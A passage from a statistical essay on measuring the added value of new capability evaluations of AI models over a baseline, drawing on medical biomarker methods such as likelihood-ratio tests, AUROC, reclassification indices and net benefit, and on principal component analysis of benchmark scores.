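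Latent tuberculosis has no reference standard, so these figures come from a statistical model that relies on earlier estimates of both tests' accuracy. Ling and colleagues considered using the skin test as the reference, but that would have meant assuming that the blood test adds nothing to it. An evaluator who labels AI models as cases according to their baseline scores likewise assumes that the capability evaluation adds nothing to the baseline.

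### Incremental validity

The idea comes from psychological testing, where it is called *incremental validity*. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (2003), credit the psychologist Lee Sechrest with first setting it out in 1963. Sechrest thought a test meant for practical use had to improve on predictions from information that psychologists collect anyway, such as a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, rather than just predict better than chance. He also wanted it to add something to simpler and cheaper tests. A review in 1984 still found only 32 studies that met its criteria, and nobody had examined the incremental validity of many common tests.

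Hunsley and Meyer call findings about incremental validity "doubly conditional" because they depend on the people studied and the outcome predicted, like any result about a test, and also on what the researcher put into the analysis first. In their example, test A explains 15% of the variation in an outcome, test B explains 20%, and the two together explain 24%. B therefore adds 9 percentage points to a baseline of A, while A adds 4 to a baseline of B. The 11 points that the tests share count toward whichever test is entered first, so a claim that a test "adds 9 points" means little without a list of what was in the baseline.

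A new test may also add value only because it measures, with less noise, something the baseline already covers. The gain in prediction is real, but it does not support a claim that the test measures something new. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, find that researchers who ignore noise in the baseline very often make such claims wrongly.

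### The chain rules

Measures in bits divide the credit exactly. Let $B$ be the baseline result, $N$ the new result and $Y$ the true status. The chain rule for mutual information is

$$I(Y;B,N)=I(Y;B)+I(Y;N\mid B)$$

The last term is how much information, on average, the new result adds for someone who already has the baseline result. Exchanging $B$ and $N$ leaves the total unchanged but divides it differently, as with the percentages above.

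For Λ, start from the probability that a case gets both results, which is $P(b\mid\text{case})\times P(n\mid\text{case},b)$. Divide it by the same product for controls and take logarithms. The weight of evidence from the pair is then the weight from the baseline plus the weight from the conditional likelihood ratio. Averaging over cases gives

$$\Lambda_{\text{cases}}(B,N)=\Lambda_{\text{cases}}(B)+\Lambda_{\text{cases}}(N\mid B)$$

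and averaging over controls gives the corresponding rule for them.

Both chain rules hold however the tests are related, but the two measures behave differently when the tests make errors independently among cases and among controls. Within each group, a model's baseline result then doesn't affect how likely it is to get a particular new result, so the conditional likelihood ratio equals the ordinary one and the new test adds exactly the Λ it has alone. McKeigue counts this additivity in favour of Λ.

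Under the same assumption, mutual information follows a different rule:

$$I(Y;N\mid B)=I(Y;N)-I(B;N)$$

The subtracted term is the information that the two results carry about each other in the whole population. It is above zero whenever both tests are informative, because someone who sees a model pass the first test can already guess that it is more likely to pass the second. Here are the figures, in bits, for two copies of the running test with independent errors:

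| | First test | Added by the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Mutual information, 1% cases | 0.0118 | 0.0115 | 0.0233 |
| Mutual information, 10% cases | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.190 |
| Mutual information, 50% cases | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.461 |

At 50% prevalence, there is only 1 bit of information to learn. The first test provides some of it, so the second adds about a third less than it would alone. At 1% prevalence, the second test adds almost as much as it would alone.

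McKeigue's objection to this is partly valid when comparing tests in the abstract, but the diminishing return is real. At 50% prevalence, a developer who has run one test should expect another to add 0.182 bits, not 0.278. Λ keeps adding up because odds can keep rising long after the status is practically certain.

### Two tests with correlated errors

Independent errors are probably rare among AI evaluations. For example, two cyber benchmarks may require the same software tool, and a model that uses the tool badly will score low on both, even if it is good at finding security flaws.

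Suppose that the scores on two tests follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 among cases and among controls. The baseline carries 2 bits, so its two means are $d_1=1.67$ apart. The new test carries 1 bit alone, so its means are $d_2=1.18$ apart. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores within each class. The best weighted combination of the scores separates cases from controls by a distance $d$, where

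$$d^2=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2-2\rho d_1d_2}{1-\rho^2}=d_1^2+\frac{(d_2-\rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second form isolates the gain. Among models of the same status, one whose baseline score is a standard deviation above average should score about $\rho$ standard deviations above average on the new test. Subtract this prediction from the new score. What remains is uncorrelated with the baseline within each class, has a variance of $1-\rho^2$, and is higher among cases by $d_2-\rho d_1$ on average. Its evidence simply adds to the baseline's. In bits, the results are:

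| Correlation within each class | Combined Λ (bits) | Gain over the baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.89 | 3.89 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.71 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.39 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes almost nine-tenths of the new test's value. At a correlation of 0.71, which is $d_2/d_1$, cases outscore controls on the new test by exactly as much as their higher baseline scores would predict, so the new score adds nothing.

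The rise after that occurs because two tests that correlate at 0.9 share mostly noise, even though they seem nearly interchangeable. The baseline responds more strongly to the capability than the new test does, so subtracting part of the new score from the baseline score removes more noise than signal. In the shared-tool example, the new score would mainly measure how well a model handles the tool, and the evaluator could use it to correct the baseline for that. The best formula gives the new score a negative weight, so between two models with equal baseline scores, the one with the *lower* new score is more likely to be a case.

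This correction can fail if the correlation changes. If an evaluator fits the formula when the correlation is 0.9, and it is 0.5 in the next generation of models, the combined score provides only about 1.0 bit, half of what the baseline provides alone. A gain that depends on a negative weight therefore needs checking on new models before anyone relies on it.

Negative correlations help most, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the evaluator adds the scores. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, prove for normally distributed data that zero correlation is often worse than the alternatives, and that negative correlation is beneficial when each test scores cases higher than controls on average. *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* finds, in simulations based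 on nearly 8,500 people from the Framingham data, that new markers added most to the standard heart-risk formula when they correlated negatively with the existing risk factors, and least when they correlated positively.

The formula uses the correlation within cases and within controls. The correlation across all models is a poor substitute, because capable models tend to outscore weak ones on both tests. With the two tests above and equal numbers of cases and controls, even completely independent errors produce an overall correlation of 0.32. An evaluator who mistook that for redundancy would underrate the new test.

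Measuring the right correlation requires labelled models, and small samples give imprecise estimates. With 20 cases and 20 controls, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the new test could add anything from half a bit of information to almost none.

### A test that is useless alone

If $d_2$ is zero, cases and controls have the same distribution of scores on the new test, so its AUROC is 0.5. The gain is then the baseline's Λ multiplied by $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.67 bits, six times what the 1-bit test adds at the same correlation.

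A direct test of how well a model handles the software tool could help interpret its cyber score, even if cases and controls handle the tool equally well and the test result alone is therefore no evidence about hacking skill. A low cyber score is weaker evidence of inability from a model that is clumsy with the tool than from one that is good with it. Statisticians call such a measure a *suppressor variable* because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another measure.

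A pass-or-fail test that is uninformative on its own can also improve a baseline. In one simulation, Ling and colleagues started with a baseline that has sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9, then added a new test that flags 70% of people whether or not they have the disease. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test adds nothing. When the tests had a moderate positive dependence within each group, adding the new test raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84.

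The probabilities implied by their settings show why. With 30% prevalence, a person with a negative baseline result has a 12.5% chance of disease. A positive result on the new test lowers this to 6.8%, and a negative result raises it to 22.7%. After a positive baseline result, the new test makes no difference. Among people who test negative on the baseline, those without the disease usually test positive on the new test, while those with the disease tend to test negative again, so a second negative makes it more likely that the baseline missed the disease.

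An evaluator who ranks candidate tests by their separate AUROCs and keeps the best few can therefore end up with several near-copies of the baseline and discard a test that would have corrected it. It is just as easy to keep a useless test, because anyone who tries enough of them alongside a baseline will find some that seem to help by chance.

### Fitting with and without the new test

To measure added value, the evaluator first fixes the baseline, preferably in writing and before looking at any new results. The next step is to fit two logistic regressions to the same labelled models, one with the baseline score $s_B$ and one with the new score $s_N$ as well:

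$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s_B\qquad\qquad\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a'+b'\,s_B+c\,s_N$$

Statisticians call these regressions *nested*, because setting $c$ to zero in the larger one gives the smaller one. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) write that the underlying question is whether the new marker is associated with the outcome given the established markers. If it is not, no method of combining it with them can improve the prediction.

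The larger regression can't fit the labels worse, since it could always set $c$ to zero and copy the smaller one. In practice some nonzero value of $c$ will match chance patterns in the sample, so the fit nearly always improves a little even when the new test is worthless. The *likelihood-ratio test* asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It uses

$$G=2\,(\log L_{\text{with}}-\log L_{\text{without}})$$

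where $L$ is the probability that each fitted regression gives to the observed labels, and the logarithms are natural. For one useless extra score and a large sample, $G$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Its average is 1, and it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In bits, the useless score improves the total log score by about 0.7 on average, and a significant result requires about 2.8. Spread over 40 models, that is 0.07 bits per model.

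Vickers and colleagues tried the test on simulated groups of 500 patients. A useless marker came out significant about 5% of the time, as it should. They also simulated a marker that was independent of the baseline and had means 0.3 standard deviations apart in cases and controls, which adds only 0.065 bits. The test detected this marker about 91% of the time, while a common test of the change in AUROC detected it in only 36% to 58% of simulations, depending on the strength of the baseline. *Testing the incremental predictive accuracy of new markers* (2013) strongly recommends against using ROC methods to test whether a marker adds to a baseline when the scores come from nested regressions.

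A significant result does not measure the size of the gain. The 5% error rate also depends on having many independent models. With a dozen models, or forty from a few families, the chi-square distribution approximates the test statistic poorly.

The more direct check is to compare the two regressions' log scores on models that were not used to fit them. Cross-validation makes good use of a small sample. The evaluator divides the models into groups, fits both regressions on all groups but one, predicts the status of the models in the omitted group, and repeats this until every group has been omitted once. The evaluator keeps each model family within a single group so that neither regression is fitted on models from the same family as those it predicts.

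Every step that uses the labels must happen inside the cross-validation loop. McKeigue calls it common malpractice to choose the most promising variables on the full data before splitting it. An equivalent mistake in AI evaluation would be to pick the best of thirty benchmarks using all the labelled models, then cross-validate only that benchmark.

The average difference in held-out log score estimates $I(Y;N\mid B)$, minus any increase in the calibration penalty from fitting the extra coefficient. A useless test therefore tends to make the held-out score worse. McKeigue gives the large-sample relationship for leave-one-out evaluation: twice the total held-out gain in nats plus twice the number of extra coefficients behaves like $G$. One useless score therefore lowers the total held-out log score by about 0.7 bits on average, the same amount by which it spuriously raises the total in the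 fitted data. A held-out likelihood ratio of 20, or 4.3 bits, corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.0047 in the likelihood-ratio test.

McKeigue applied the method to 101 people with colorectal cancer and 141 without it. The baseline was a standard stool test for blood, to which he added a profile of 201 kinds of gut bacteria. Because 201 free coefficients would have fitted a lot of noise, he used a technique that shrinks most of them towards zero. Adding the profile improved the held-out log score by 60.2 bits in total, which is very strong evidence of added value. The estimated Λ rose from 3 to 6.5 bits.

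The gain of 60.2 bits across 242 people is about 0.25 bits each, much less than the 3.5 bits by which Λ rose. The log score measures information about status, and with this mix of patients there are only 0.98 bits per person to learn, some of which the baseline already supplies. Λ has no such limit, and exaggerated probabilities can inflate it, so the log score is safer for deciding whether the bacteria help at all.

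### Whether a gain justifies using the test

A new evaluation can add real information to a baseline and still not be worth adopting. Some psychologists have come close to arguing otherwise about hiring tests. Hunsley and Meyer cite a review by Schmidt and Hunter in which tests of general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with job performance. Adding a sample of the work raised the combined correlation to 0.63, and Schmidt and Hunter interpreted this 24% increase as a 24% increase in the tests' usefulness to the employer. One of Hunsley and Meyer's reviewers called this claim controversial.

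The argument is weaker for a safeguard, which a developer either adds or doesn't. When the two copies of the running test have independent errors and prevalence is 10%, the second copy adds 0.085 bits of information. A model that passes both copies has a 64% probability of being a case, compared with 10% for one that passes only one and 0.7% for one that passes neither. A developer who adds the safeguard only when this probability is above 70% will leave it off every model, and one whose threshold is 0.5% will add it to every model. Both would make the same decisions without the second copy, so the information it adds is of no use to them.

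A developer with a 5% threshold does benefit from the second test, but only on models that the first test doesn't flag. Of 1,000 models, the first test flags 260. The second test can't change the decision on these, because even after a negative result each has a 10% probability of being a case. Among the other 740, the second test finds 16 of the 20 missed cases and raises 144 false alarms. At this threshold, 19 false alarms offset one case found, so the net gain is equivalent to 8.4 cases, or one for every 88 runs of the second test. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a run. It probably is for an automated benchmark, but the developer might reasonably decline if each run were a laboratory trial with 76 novices.

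With a 50% threshold, neither test changes any decisions alone, but using both does. Running the second test on the 260 models that passed the first identifies 100 that pass both, of which 64 are cases. A developer who had rejected the first test because it changed no decisions would have missed this. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on decisions for the whole battery of tests, at their own threshold.

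Hunsley and Meyer note that the psychologist Paul Meehl asked in 1959 whether better prediction leads to better treatment, and that another psychologist, Jerry Wiggins, warned in 1973 that a gain may be too small to justify its cost. They add that a regression combines scores in the best way for the sample, while people combine them less consistently, so a gain in the regression may not improve people's decisions. But they also describe a 1981 experiment in which six medical residents diagnosed 13 neurological patients more accurately when they had the results of a personality questionnaire as well as the usual medical information. A developer could run a similar experiment on its own safety reviewers, giving them the new evaluation's results for some past models but not others.

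A test that does not change one decision may still inform another. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of watching a client who reports a fear of social situations. The observation may add little to the diagnosis, which the client's account already supports, but it can show whether treatment should include training in social skills. Similarly, a detailed cyber evaluation might not change a developer's decision to add safeguards but still help the developer choose which requests to block.

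## Statistics for reporting added value

Fitting the baseline with and without a new evaluation gives every AI model two probabilities of being a case. At least six statistics summarize the difference between the two sets of probabilities in a single number: the changes in AUROC, Λ, log score and net benefit, and two *reclassification* indices, which track whether probabilities moved in the right direction. On the same data, these statistics can lead to different conclusions about whether the new evaluation helps.

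### Change in AUROC and the choice of controls

The change in AUROC is the AUROC of the larger regression minus that of the smaller one. A rise of 0.02 means that, on balance, two more case-control pairs in every hundred are in the right order.

The increase in AUROC from a new test depends heavily on the baseline. McKeigue gives the example of a biomarker that carries 1 bit of Λ and is independent of the baseline. In one study, researchers choose controls with the same baseline characteristics as the cases (*matching*), so the baseline can't distinguish the two groups. Its AUROC is 0.50, and adding the biomarker raises AUROC to 0.80. In another study, the controls aren't matched, and the baseline carries 2 bits and has an AUROC of 0.88. Adding the same biomarker raises AUROC only to 0.925.

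The gain shrinks because AUROC depends only on which member of a pair ranks higher. A baseline with an AUROC of 0.88 already has most pairs in the right order, and extra evidence about those pairs does not raise the AUROC.

An evaluator of AI models could get a rise in AUROC of 0.30 by pairing each case with a control that has the same baseline score, or 0.045 by including all the models that face the decision. McKeigue calls matching the most efficient design for discovering new biomarkers. But the rise from a matched sample greatly overstates what a developer would see on unmatched models, so a report has to say how the evaluator chose the controls.

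McKeigue blames small rises in AUROC for a mistaken belief that nothing useful can be added to a baseline with an AUROC of 0.9 or more. One bit is the same amount of evidence whatever the baseline, as he says, but it can improve decisions less when the baseline is already strong, so the small rises in AUROC partly reflect a real loss of value. Suppose prevalence and the threshold probability are both 10%, and scores for cases and controls are normally distributed with equal variance. A 1-bit test has a net benefit of 0.044 when used alone, but adding it to a 2-bit baseline raises net benefit by only 0.010. The gain in net benefit is smaller by a factor of about 4.6, and the gain in AUROC is smaller by a factor of about 6.6.

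### DeLong's test and nested regressions

Researchers often check a change in AUROC with DeLong's test, which divides the change by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. This test can conflict with the regression's own significance test for the added predictor. Vickers and colleagues cite a study in which body mass index was a significant predictor of high-grade prostate cancer after adjustment for the established predictors (p = 0.001), but adding it raised AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725, which was not a significant change (p = 0.6).

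Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) attribute such contradictions to DeLong's test in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*. When a new predictor is useless, its fitted coefficient is close to zero, so the regressions with and without it rank people almost identically. The change in AUROC then has a median near zero and a long right tail, rather than the normal distribution that DeLong's test assumes. Fitting and comparing the regressions on the same people worsens the problem, because both AUROCs are then too high and their errors are strongly correlated.

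In simulations by Vickers and colleagues, DeLong's test flagged useless predictors as improvements at most 0.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Because the test was so conservative, it also detected useful predictors much less often than the likelihood-ratio test did, especially when the baseline was strong.

Vickers and colleagues conclude that one test is enough, because the likelihood-ratio test and a comparison of AUROCs both test whether the new predictor carries any information that the baseline lacks. Requiring both to be significant only makes a real gain harder to detect. They still recommend reporting the AUROCs, from held-out data, to describe the size of the gain.

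Statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration objected to this criticism of AUROC. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, point out that DeLong's test is meant for comparing two finished models on fresh data. In their simulations, it had a false-positive rate close to 5% when used that way. They also describe a different AUROC test for nested models. This test assumes normally distributed predictors and has about the same power as the likelihood-ratio test.

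The likelihood-ratio test can produce too many false positives in small samples. With 30 cases, 60 controls and 15 predictors already in the baseline, Chen and colleagues found that it flagged a useless sixteenth predictor 10.3% of the time. The rate fell to 5.5% with 480 cases and 480 controls. Few evaluators have even 90 labelled AI models, so they should be wary of a *p*-value just under 0.05, although a baseline of one or two scores would probably inflate the false-positive rate less than one of 15.

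DeLong's test, run on fresh data, compares two particular fitted formulas, so it suits a developer about to adopt one of them. The likelihood-ratio test instead tests whether the new evaluation adds any information to the baseline. With few labelled models, an evaluation can add information even though the formula fitted to it ranks new models no better than the baseline does.

### Reclassification indices

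In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed two alternatives to the change in AUROC. According to Enserro and Miller's *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (2025), researchers sought new measures because predictors clearly associated with an outcome often barely changed AUROC, especially when the baseline was strong.

The first alternative is the *net reclassification improvement*, or NRI. An analyst sorts everyone into risk categories, once with the old probabilities and once with the new ones, and counts who moves up or down:

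$$\text{NRI}=\big[P(\text{up}\mid\text{case})-P(\text{down}\mid\text{case})\big]+\big[P(\text{down}\mid\text{control})-P(\text{up}\mid\text{control})\big]$$

Reclassification is useful when decisions depend on risk categories. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* cites a guideline that bases people's care on whether their ten-year risk of coronary heart disease is below 6%, 6% to 20%, or above 20%. A new blood test matters to a patient if it moves them into a different category, which AUROC doesn't measure. A developer that responds differently to a 3%, a 20% and a 70% probability of a dangerous capability has the same reason to care about categories. Reclassification may also be more sensitive than AUROC, as Pencina and colleagues found when they added HDL cholesterol to a prediction of heart disease.

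Where nobody agrees on the categories, analysts use a *category-free* NRI, which counts any rise in probability as "up" and any fall as "down". The other index, the *integrated discrimination improvement* or IDI, takes account of how far probabilities move. It starts from the gap between the average probability among cases and the average among controls, and measures how much the new test widens that gap:

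$$\text{IDI}=\big(\bar p_{\text{cases}}-\bar p_{\text{controls}}\big)_{\text{new}}-\big(\bar p_{\text{cases}}-\bar p_{\text{controls}}\big)_{\text{old}}$$

NRI and IDI are on very different scales. *Circulating Biomarkers for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease* (Wong and Tse, 2021) reports a protein that improved prediction with an NRI of 18.6% and an IDI of 0.25%. Another marker raised AUROC by 0.03 with an NRI of 25%. NRI is the sum of two net proportions with different denominators and can be anywhere from −2 to 2, so an NRI of 25% does not mean that a quarter of patients were classified better. Enserro and Miller note that critics prefer separate figures for cases and controls, because an improvement in one group can hide harm in the other.

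### A real second test and a sham one

We compare the six indices using the running test at 10% prevalence, where its calibrated probabilities are 31% after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one. In the first comparison, the evaluator adds a second test of the same quality with independent errors. In the second, the evaluator adds no information but doubles the shifts in log odds, as in the section on bits, which changes the probabilities to 64% and 0.7%.

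| Change in | Real second test | Exaggeration only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.096 | 0 |
| Category-free NRI | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| NRI with two categories, split at 50% | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| IDI | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Λ estimated from stated probabilities (bits) | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Gain in log score (bits per model) | +0.085 | −0.103 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | −0.019 | +0.029 |
| Net benefit at a 50% threshold | +0.028 | −0.100 |

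NRI, IDI and estimated Λ are exactly the same for the sham as for the real test. The exaggeration moves 80% of cases up and 80% of controls down, because the original test classified 80% of each group correctly. AUROC doesn't change, and the log score, Brier score and net benefit get worse.

The exact ties for IDI and Λ depend on doubling the shifts. But the category-free NRI ignores the size of a move, so increasing every shift by 1% would also produce an NRI of 1.2.

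A regression that overfits a small sample tends to exaggerate in this way, so a useless predictor can seem to help. Suppose the larger regression includes the result of a coin toss for each model. If overfitting stretches the probabilities by more than the coin moves them, the category-free NRI is again 1.2.

Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, found the same fault in a simulation. Both NRI and IDI could be improved without new information, even over the model that had generated the data, which was the best possible model. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, showed that a useless predictor is likely to get a positive NRI even when the models are fit on one dataset and NRI is calculated on a large, separate one. They prefer measures based on the ROC curve, net benefit or the Brier score, which miscalibration cannot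 inflate.

Pencina, who helped invent the indices, replied with Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014). They insist that analysts must calibrate the models before measuring what a predictor adds. They also argue that Hilden and Gerds's example does not apply in practice, because any regression fitted by maximum likelihood automatically has the right average probability.

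The first point is sound, but mean calibration isn't enough to make the indices reliable. Suppose the evaluator reports 36% after a positive and 0.9% after a negative. For 1,000 models, these probabilities add up to 100 expected cases, the correct number. The category-free NRI and the IDI are still positive, at 1.2 and 0.04, although the log score gets worse by 0.016 bits per model. Maximum likelihood also guarantees the right average only on the data used for fitting, not on new models.

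If both sets of probabilities are fully calibrated, IDI equals the change in the scaled Brier score. For the real second test, the Brier score falls by 0.019. Dividing this by 0.09, the Brier score of a constant 10% prediction, gives a change of 0.21 in the scaled score. An evaluator can therefore report the scaled Brier score. Its change means the same thing as IDI when calibration is good, and the score itself falls when calibration is bad.

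Even with sensible categories, NRI can weight errors inappropriately. With two categories, it is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity, so it weights the two equally regardless of the relative harm of missed cases and false positives. At a 5% threshold, the real second test raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.96 and lowers specificity from 0.80 to 0.64. The NRI is zero, although the previous section showed that the second test is worth 8.4 extra cases per 1,000 models to a developer with that threshold. Enserro and Miller describe a weighted NRI that can reflect the relative harm, but an analyst who knows it can calculate net benefit directly.

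### Three answers about bowel cancer

In McKeigue's bowel-cancer data from the previous section, adding a profile of gut bacteria to the stool test improved the held-out log score by 0.25 bits per person and raised estimated Λ from 3 to 6.5 bits. AUROC rose only from 0.892 to 0.932. McKeigue warns that a reader who saw only the AUROCs might conclude that the profile adds little.

If the weights of evidence followed bell curves, we could convert each AUROC to Λ with the formula from the section on bits. An AUROC of 0.892 corresponds to 2.2 bits and 0.932 to 3.2 bits, so the bacteria would have added 1 bit instead of 3.5. The formula fails here mainly because the stool test doesn't produce bell curves. Most people without cancer had a reading of zero. Cases with slightly raised readings and cases with very high readings both outrank them, so both count the same toward AUROC, but a very high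 reading adds much more to Λ.

Another possible reason is that some stated probabilities were too confident. A weight of 6 bits against cancer should be 64 times as common among people without cancer as among people with it. In McKeigue's smoothed estimates from the held-out predictions, it was only about 7 times as common, worth about 2.8 bits. As the sham example shows, such overconfidence can inflate Λ. But with 101 cases, this part of the distribution depends on very few people, so the shortfall could also come from chance or the smoothing.

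McKeigue's adjustment for such mismatches, described in the section on bits, raises Λ with the bacteria to 7.3 bits and AUROC to 0.990. These figures need caution because the adjustment assumes that the stated weights are right and removes some of the confident errors that contradict them. In the actual data, the combined test put 93.2% of the 14,241 case-control pairs in the right order, compared with the 99% implied by the adjusted AUROC.

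The log score helps decide between the two accounts because exaggeration lowers it. For calibrated bell-curve tests and this mix of patients, going from 2.2 to 3.2 bits would raise the log score by about 0.12 bits per person, and going from 3 to 6.5 bits would raise it by about 0.26. The observed gain of 0.25 is much closer to the second. The match may be partly luck, since the real distributions aren't bell curves, and part of the gain could come from a poor fit in the regression that used the stool test alone. Still, the bacteria seem to have added considerably more than one would infer from the change in AUROC.

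None of these figures measures whether adding the bacteria to the stool test would change a doctor's decisions. McKeigue comes closest with an example in which 5% of patients with symptoms have cancer and doctors order a colonoscopy when the risk of cancer is at least 1%. Of 1,000 such patients, the combined test would spare 836 without cancer a colonoscopy and miss one of the 50 cancers. He calculates these numbers from the adjusted distributions, and only for the combined test. Calculating the change in net benefit would require the same numbers for the stool test alone.

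### Disagreement in a study of sleep apnoea

Researchers still report these indices side by side, and they still conflict. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking inflammation-nutrition and TyG-related indices for 5-year mortality risk in adults*, studied 3,503 American adults with probable sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Their baseline for predicting death within five years included age, sex, smoking and other routine facts. To this they added five indices based on blood tests and body measurements:

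| Measure | Result of adding the five indices | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | From 0.817 to 0.835 | 0.108 |
| Category-free NRI | 0.277 | Below 0.001 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Better fit | Below 0.001 |

A reader could conclude that the study found no improvement or a large one, depending on whether they looked only at AUROC or only at NRI. The non-significant change in AUROC is weak evidence that the indices are useless, because comparisons of nested models on the data used to fit them tend to miss real gains. NRI adds little support for an improvement, since a useless set of predictors can also produce a positive value. The likelihood-ratio test is the best of the three, but its *p*-value is probably too small because Liu and colleagues picked the five indices from seven candidates partly by their performance on the same people.

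The NRI sometimes gives weaker evidence of added value than the likelihood-ratio test. When Liu and colleagues added just one index, which combines body mass, a blood protein and white-cell counts, the likelihood-ratio test again gave a *p*-value below 0.001, but the NRI was 0.033 and not significant (*p* = 0.557).

They also tested both models on 200 patients from six Chinese hospitals, 18 of whom died within five years. AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.697, but the confidence intervals were far too wide to establish a difference. The Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.089, but both models did worse on this measure than giving every patient a 9% risk, which would have scored 0.082. Both had calibration slopes near 0.4, meaning that their probabilities were much too extreme.

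The larger model had a higher net benefit only at thresholds of about 14% to 30%, and the baseline was better at lower ones. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as preliminary and advise against using the model for decisions without recalibrating it. The range of thresholds is also uncertain because there were only 18 deaths.

### What to report

A report on a new capability evaluation should first give the gain in log score on held-out models, because neither a useless test nor exaggerated probabilities can raise it on average. It should include both the total gain and the average per model. The total shows how strong the evidence of added value is, and the average shows how much a developer can expect to learn about one more model. A total of 4 bits could come from 0.4 bits on each of ten models or 0.004 bits on each of a thousand, and only the first is likely to interest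 a developer.

AUROC is still useful for describing how well each regression ranks models. Readers need both AUROCs, not just the difference, because a rise of 0.045 from 0.88 can represent as much evidence as a rise of 0.30 from 0.50. They also need to know whether the evaluator matched the controls on the baseline. For confidence intervals around the change, Enserro and Miller recommend the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of results from repeated resampling. In their simulations, intervals based on a bell curve were appropriate only when the new predictor had a strong effect. With AI models, the evaluator should resample whole model families.

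Λ among cases and among controls is also worth reporting if the probabilities are well calibrated and the sample isn't tiny. It is the easiest of these measures to apply to a developer with a different prevalence or baseline, provided the new test's errors are independent of that baseline. A calibration curve for each regression lets readers judge whether to believe the estimate.

Whether to adopt the evaluation depends on how net benefit with it compares with net benefit without it, across the thresholds developers might use and at several prevalences. McGeechan (2014) advises against choosing clinically useful predictors by AUROC or the reclassification measures, because they ignore the consequences of acting on a prediction, and recommends a measure such as net benefit.

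A report can leave out NRI and IDI. The reclassification table behind NRI is more useful than the index, and *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends the table where relevant risk categories exist. The table shows a developer how many cases would gain a safeguard because of the new evaluation, how many would lose one, and the same for controls. The developer most needs to see these four numbers separately, and the index loses them by adding them together with equal weights.

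## General capability as the baseline for AI evaluations

All these comparisons depend on what the evaluator puts in the baseline. For AI models, a strong baseline is easy to find, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary programming already give a fair idea of how a model will do on a hacking test. A new hacking evaluation therefore has to improve on the prediction a developer could make from those scores.

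### One component behind many benchmarks

Researchers usually measure this overlap with *principal component analysis*, or PCA. They start from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance measures how well a single number summarises the table. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

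If $p$ benchmarks all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component is simply their sum, and its share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

With many benchmarks, this is close to $r$ itself.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, applied PCA to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, for which the formula gives the first component a 70% share of the variance. Its measured share was 70.8%. The researchers used each model's position on this component as a general capabilities score and checked which safety benchmarks merely followed that score. They worried that developers could present general progress as progress on safety. Many people treated MT-Bench, which grades conversations, as a measure of alignment with human preferences, but it had a rank correlation of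 0.79 with the capabilities score.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses newer and more varied data. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. For the PCA, Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of tests as different as graduate-level science questions, programming and games.

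Some components would look large even in meaningless data, so Epoch AI also ran the PCA on a table of random numbers of the same shape, a check called *parallel analysis*. The second component was borderline by this standard, and the later ones were about as large as noise would produce. The second component gives positive weights to tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

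Estimating missing scores from neighbouring ones may make the table look more one-dimensional than complete results would, because the estimates follow the pattern of the scores around them. The choice of models has an even larger effect. Suppose general ability accounts for 70% of the variance on each benchmark across all models, so that any two benchmarks correlate at 0.7. Among frontier models alone, general ability might have half the standard deviation, which cuts its variance to a quarter, from 0.7 to 0.175. If everything else varies as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.175/0.475, or 0.37.

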